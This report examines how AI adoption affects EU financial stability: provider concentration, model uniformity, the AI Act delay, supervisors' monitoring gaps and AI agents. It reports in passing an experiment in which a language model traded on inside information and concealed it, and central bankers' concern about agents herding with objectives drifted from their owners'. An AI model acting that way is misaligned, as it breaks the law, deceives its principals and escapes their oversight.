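Cecchetti and colleagues write that DORA applies to critical providers only for their cloud computing and does not address the systemic risks those providers create. The first claim seems inconsistent with the list of 19 critical providers, which includes telecoms and software companies. The second is partly right. The authorities considered systemic relevance when they chose the 19, but their oversight aims to make each provider more resilient and does not reduce the number of banks that depend on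 it.

### What supervisors can see

In early 2025 the FSB surveyed its members on how they monitor AI and received 28 replies, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on adoption, mostly through surveys of firms. Fewer than half collected it every year, and none did so more often. Firms also answer the same question differently. For example, one bank may report a model it bought and then modified as external, while another may report such a model as its own.

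Supervisors can learn from these surveys what firms use AI for and how much of it comes from outside the firm, but much less about whether firms' models behave alike. Only a few authorities collected anything on market correlations, and some of what they collected was firms' rankings of herding against other risks.

Suppose ten funds sell the same bond on the same morning. They may share a model, or use different models trained on the same data. They may also have sold without using AI, because they read the same bad news, which Hansen and Lee, following earlier research, call "spurious herding". To tell these cases apart, a supervisor would need to know which model influenced each sale and what the fund would have done without it. Secrecy about training data makes this harder.

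The FSB says that direct indicators, such as measures of how AI models interact or results from stress tests, are currently unavailable. It proposes that authorities instead count the firms that use each popular model, test whether prices become more volatile or correlated where AI use grows, or find out how much trading runs without human approval. Counting firms seems the most practical, though it would overstate uniformity where firms adapt a model heavily and understate it where rival models share training data.

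The FSB found little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations affect markets, but this is not very reassuring because so few authorities are looking. That so few are looking gives some support to Finance Watch's complaint that supervisors cannot keep up, although on herding they lack basic facts about who uses which AI systems, let alone explanations of individual outputs.

### The ESRB advisers' map of risks

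Cecchetti and colleagues begin with what is already known about financial crises and ask how AI might make each cause worse. They name five sources of systemic risk:

- **Liquidity mismatch:** institutions owe money at short notice but hold assets they cannot sell quickly.
- **Common exposure:** many institutions would lose from the same event.
- **Interconnectedness:** one institution's losses spread to others.
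- **Lack of substitutability:** very few suppliers offer a critical service.
- **Leverage:** borrowing magnifies booms and busts.

They compare these with eleven existing features of AI and two hypothetical ones, self-aware AI and complete human reliance on AI. The difficulty of monitoring AI affects all five sources. Provider concentration and model uniformity each affect four. For example, if firms use similar models, they have similar exposures, and borrowing makes their joint reaction to a shock more damaging. If they discover that the model is faulty, they may all stop following its recommendations at once. AI's untested legal status affects only substitutability, because a court ruling could disable a provider that firms cannot easily replace.

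The map is based on reasoning and shows which links the advisers consider plausible. They acknowledge that it does not show how strong each link is, so a feature with two links could be more dangerous than one with four. This weakens the support that their ranking seemed to give Finance Watch. Monitoring ranks first because it is linked to the most sources. The feature closest to the black-box complaint, that nobody can explain why a model gave a particular output, ranks last with a single link. The two features overlap, however, since a model that nobody understands is also hard to monitor.

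The report's data are mostly about adoption and market structure. In a spring 2023 survey of 85 EU banks, most were neither using AI nor planning to use it soon. The advisers warn that such figures quickly go out of date. They also report that four suppliers have more than half the market for financial risk-management software, which suggests that some uniformity existed before generative AI.

The proposals include adjusting banks' capital and liquidity requirements, using circuit breakers more widely, and revising the rules on insider trading. The insider trading rules need revision because experimenters have seen a language model trade on inside information and then conceal that it had done so. Investment products would carry labels showing when and how they use AI. AI providers would need a financial stake in the outcome, and firms would have to show that they understand the AI they use.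 Supervisors would get more staff and computing power, and ideally their own AI systems, with EU countries sharing the cost.

The advisers think existing tools, once recalibrated, are probably sufficient, but they write that provider concentration and model uniformity may require "fundamental changes beyond the current prudential framework". Official warnings centre on these two risks, so the reassurance is limited. Giving AI providers a stake would also require clear rules on legal responsibility, as would Philipponnat's liability proposal, and the EU authorities that monitor systemic risk have no power to regulate those providers. The advisers do not estimate how much extra capital banks should hold against AI risks, which would require data on shared models that supervisors do not yet collect.

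## From monitoring to the dispute over binding rules, November 2025 to December 2026

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to amend the Act before that date. An omnibus is a single law that changes several others. According to Euronews (2025), this one would delay the duties until December 2027.

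### The delay to the AI Act

Peter Norwood of Finance Watch called the plan a "deregulate to accelerate" strategy that would harm consumers. He told Euronews that a biased model could deny someone a loan, or that an insurer could charge more because of predicted health, without the person's knowledge or consent. Lending and health insurance are among the few financial uses on the Act's high-risk list, so the delay affected protections that Finance Watch already thought too narrow.

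The gap is narrower than Norwood's warning suggests, because other EU law, including data protection law, continues to apply in the meantime. But a woman denied credit by a lender's model in early 2027 may find discrimination hard to prove, because the AI Act will not yet require the lender to keep records of how the system worked.

AFME, the banks' lobby, made the delay its highest priority in a January position paper, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Parliament approved the law on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council of the EU, where national governments vote, adopted it on 29 June. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline, and is in force.

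The leasing industry's federation, Leaseurope, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The European consumer organisation BEUC was relieved that the stricter rules for credit scoring and for life and health insurance had survived. In *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), it still considered the delay a significant setback and thought further deregulation possible.

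For financial stability the 16 months probably matter little, since the postponed duties never dealt with shared models or shared suppliers.

### The Parliament's resolution

Six days after the Commission's proposal, the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution, *Impact of artificial intelligence on the financial sector* (2025), which agrees with much of Finance Watch's diagnosis. It says supervisors are short of AI expertise and of tools for assessing advanced models. It warns that concentration among AI providers of investment advice may lead to herding, because their models are similar and their data sources limited. It adds that most financial firms rely on a few third-party providers, which weakens the firms' bargaining power and could create systemic risk if they cannot switch providers quickly.

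The Parliament mostly disagreed with Finance Watch on remedies. It called existing financial legislation "mainly sufficient" for AI in its current form and warned that more legislation would add complexity and uncertainty. Finance Watch wanted the AI Act extended to all financial services, but the Parliament only noted in its resolution that the Commission can reassess the high-risk list. It asked the Commission for practical guidance on how existing rules apply to AI and asked supervisors to interpret those rules consistently.

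The Parliament's most specific request on stability concerns DORA, which requires financial firms to plan how they would leave a technology supplier. The Parliament asked the Commission and the European supervisory authorities to assess whether such plans are feasible for AI models that run on a provider's own infrastructure, especially when the provider is outside the EU. An exit plan that works for stored data may not work for a model. A bank can copy its customer files to another cloud unchanged, but a replacement language model may answer the same request differently, so the bank has to repeat its tests before relying on it.

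But the resolution also recommends that supervisors put tangible, operational risks ahead of "abstract or theoretical concerns". Herding through shared models is largely theoretical so far, partly because few authorities collect the data that would show whether it happens. A supervisor who took the advice literally would therefore have a reason not to look for it. Parliament presumably did not intend this, since the same paragraph stresses monitoring of opacity, market concentration and loss of accountability.

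### Voluntary practices or binding standards

On 10 June 2026 the FSB opened a consultation on sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. The draft included case studies, and the FSB asked whether the practices suited newer kinds of AI such as generative models and AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction).

Finance Watch welcomed the practices and agreed with the risks listed, but said voluntary adoption would not be enough, given those risks and the very rapid growth of AI capabilities. It wanted the FSB to go beyond industry practices and monitoring and work with national authorities on regulatory and supervisory standards that countries would then write into law.

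International bank capital rules already work this way. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision agrees standards that have no legal force, and its members write them into their own laws. The FSB's lack of legal power is therefore no obstacle in principle, though the process usually takes years.

A stronger argument for binding rules than the speed of AI, which Finance Watch did not make in its reply, is that a bank bears only part of the cost of its own outages. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a bank could keep a second AI supplier ready for €5m a year. Without one, outages would cost the bank an average of €3m a year, and its customers and other banks another €4m. The second supplier is worth €7m to everyone together but only €3m to the bank, so a well-run bank would not pay for it. Most systemic risks involve the same problem. A voluntary code can recommend the spending,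 but a bank that follows the recommendation will have higher costs than competitors that don't.

This argument only supports standards that address the risks between firms. If the law only required every bank to test and document its own models, ten banks could all comply while using the same model. Finance Watch's reply doesn't set out what the standards for financial stability should require. It is more specific on consumer protection and financial inclusion, where it offers its recommendations for EU law as a basis for international rules.

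The opposing case at Eurofi in March 2026 was to apply the existing rules before adding new ones specific to finance. Much of this case concerned overlap, because financial firms already have legal duties on data quality, outsourcing, model risk and discrimination. The Parliament had also complained that supervisors interpret the same rules differently. More legislation could make this worse, whereas guidance could clarify what a bank's existing duties mean for a language model.

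Opponents of binding rules can also point to how quickly AI changes. The EU passed the AI Act in June 2024, but lenders will not have to follow its high-risk rules until December 2027. A law on AI agents could take similarly long to apply, and by then firms might no longer use the technology it describes. The example is slightly unfair, because the industry itself asked for part of the delay.

Not everyone in the Eurofi debate was comfortable with the present framework. According to a contribution on the UK, firms were moving AI into live, core processes, and its outcomes "cannot always be fully explained in real time". This is close to Finance Watch's premise about black boxes. The contribution still called for space for innovation and a regulatory landscape ready for "uncharted waters".

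Both sides accept that AI in finance needs rules and that supervisors should look for gaps, but they disagree on whether existing law should have to fail before new rules are added. Waiting may be tolerable for frequent, small harms to consumers, since courts can compensate individuals later. It is a worse policy for rare, large events such as financial crises, because those losses are much harder to compensate afterwards.

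### AI agents and circuit breakers

Some central bankers were by then doubting that existing rules would stay adequate. In *Agents of change*, a speech to the ECB's forum in Sintra, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) pointed out that the authorities had not designed their frameworks with autonomous agents in mind. She thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything an agent does. This complicates the case made at Eurofi, because human oversight is one of the main safeguards in the existing approach.

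Trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, and Breeden did not claim that agents were already moving markets. She argued for acting early because AI was improving quickly. The length of software task that the best models could complete had been doubling about every seven months in 2019, and about every four months by 2024. She said central banks "were surprised this Spring" and should expect to be surprised again.

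She worries that AI agents could herd in markets without human involvement, especially if their objectives have drifted from those their owners set. Regulators would then need to know whether the system can monitor and contain the agents' collective behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its own model properly.

The Bank of England, the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulated markets of language-model agents to find out which features of their design cause herding. This work could begin to show the effects of traders sharing a model, which Hansen and Lee did not test. The results will depend on how closely the simulated market resembles a real one.

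Breeden suggested that such work could explore three kinds of protection:

- whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough as they are
- whether agents' objectives could include public goals as well as profit
- whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a collapse

The second idea would be difficult to leave to individual firms. An agent that holds back from selling in a falling market gets a worse price than its competitors' agents, so a fund would have little reason to restrain its agent unless every fund had to.

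The third, a market-wide halt, is the most concrete, though Breeden raised it as a question rather than a proposal. Individual firms' kill switches remove buyers while the market stays open. A market-wide halt avoids this by stopping trading for everyone, so nobody has to sell at a falling price and people have time to look for the fault.

Whether the pause helps depends on what caused the selling. If ten funds share a model that has misread an inflation figure, an hour may be long enough for somebody to notice and override it. If the figure is correct and the bond is worth less, the same funds will sell when trading resumes. A halt aimed only at AI agents would also require firms to tell exchanges reliably which orders come from agents.

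### Cyberattacks and shared providers

Breeden's most urgent worry was AI-driven cyberattacks, not herding. The UK's AI Security Institute had described a step change in the ability of AI agents to carry out such attacks. In an August letter, the chair of the FSB also put AI-driven cyberattacks first and said that concentration among providers amplifies the risk.

Concentration matters here because, if hundreds of banks depend on one supplier, they all need the same software patch at the same time, and they all suffer if it is defective. Once AI has helped a supplier find a weakness, the supplier issues a patch. Attackers can study the patch to identify the weakness, then use it against every customer that has not yet installed the patch. Customers therefore need to install patches quickly, but haste is also risky. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted organisations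 around the world, although no attacker was involved.

Breeden focused on preparing for failures at many firms at once. She asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in a programme Ukraine launched in 2022, and whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems. Both measures would limit the damage from an outage, whatever its cause, without requiring anyone to explain an AI model.

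Christine Lagarde, president of the ECB and chair of the ESRB, discussed agents, cyberattacks and dependence on foreign models together in a speech on 1 October 2026, published as the ECB's *Where AI risks meet* (2026). Her adoption figures, reported in The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026), were the most recent from a senior EU official. Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks were using generative AI. In a 2026 survey, only 5% of asset managers reported letting AI recommend investments or trade with full or partial autonomy.

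The first figure suggests a large increase in AI use since the spring 2023 survey, in which most EU banks were not yet using AI, but the two groups of banks are different. A bank also counts as a user whether its AI approves loans or summarises meetings.

The 5% figure is more informative, but it doesn't measure herding risk either. Ten managers who each approve the same model's recommendation will sell the same bond, just as ten autonomous agents would. The main difference is that the agents would sell faster. The figure also includes managers who let AI make recommendations but not trade, so the share using agents that can place orders alone may be smaller.

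Lagarde repeated the ESRB advisers' warning about model uniformity and cited newer evidence on cyberattacks. The latest models could complete all of a simulated 32-step attack that models from late 2025 had completed only in part. The ESRB has warned that the time between the first use of a weakness and widespread automated attacks could shrink from weeks to hours.

She also described a real case of provider concentration. In June 2026 a US export-control directive covered two advanced AI models, and their provider suspended access, abruptly cutting Europe off. Users regained access to the general-use model some weeks later, but the other remained available only to organisations that the US administration had vetted.

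Official warnings had mostly concerned a technical failure or a bankruptcy. In this case, a foreign government's decision cut off access while the provider's computers were still working. A bank with two American suppliers has some protection against a breakdown at one of them, but little against an order that covers both. The Parliament's request to test exit plans for suppliers outside the EU looks more practical after this episode than it did in November 2025. Data on how many banks lost something critical, and how long they took to replace it, would be better evidence of how easily suppliers can be replaced than any survey so far.

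Lagarde had already called for international rules, and in June she compared the cooperation that AI requires with nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Next Web (2026). Her proposal is at least as ambitious as Finance Watch's request to the FSB, but it addresses a different danger. Finance Watch is mainly concerned with how financial firms use AI, whereas Lagarde is concerned about cyberattacks, which can come from outside the financial sector. By November she was calling AI-amplified cyber threats her biggest immediate concern for global finance, as EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026) reported.

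### The ECB study of November 2026

On 18 November the ECB published *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), a study that combines recent surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and new research. Its main finding, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), is that relying on a small group of AI providers can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use the technology for different tasks.

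That last point extends the usual account of concentration. A bank may use a language model to detect fraud while an asset manager uses the same model to research companies. A regulator comparing their portfolios might see no connection, but an outage or a flaw in the model would affect both firms.

The study also describes how AI could cause losses at a financial firm whether or not the firm uses AI itself. For example, a bank that has lent to a translation agency could lose money if the agency's customers switch to AI and the agency fails. According to an indicator developed for the study, a sizeable share of companies were exposed to opportunities and risks from AI, mainly in information technology and finance.

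The adoption data are broad:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| EU enterprises using at least one AI technology | about 13.5% in 2024 | about 20% in 2025 |
| Automation's share of task-oriented conversations on Claude.ai | 27% in January 2025 | 39% in August 2025 |

The first row comes from Eurostat and covers companies of all kinds. The second comes from Anthropic and describes people increasingly handing whole tasks to its chatbot instead of working through them with its help. Both suggest that AI use is growing and becoming more autonomous. The study cautions that its survey results are not directly comparable, because definitions, populations and questions differ. Neither row measures how many banks depend on the same provider, so the warning about shared providers rests more on reasoning than on data.

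The study appeared in the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), whose foreword says that heavy reliance on "a small cluster of third-party providers" amplifies operational risk. The review analyses the risk of losses from debt-financed AI investment separately from the risk created by financial firms' use of AI. An investor that uses no AI can still lose money on the bonds of a company that borrowed too much to build data centres.

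The study recommended collecting better data on how firms use AI, overseeing critical providers more closely, adapting market safeguards and strengthening supervisors' capabilities. In the EU, DORA already provides a legal basis for overseeing critical providers, but the authorities would have to bring the developers of the main AI models under it to cover the dependence the study describes.
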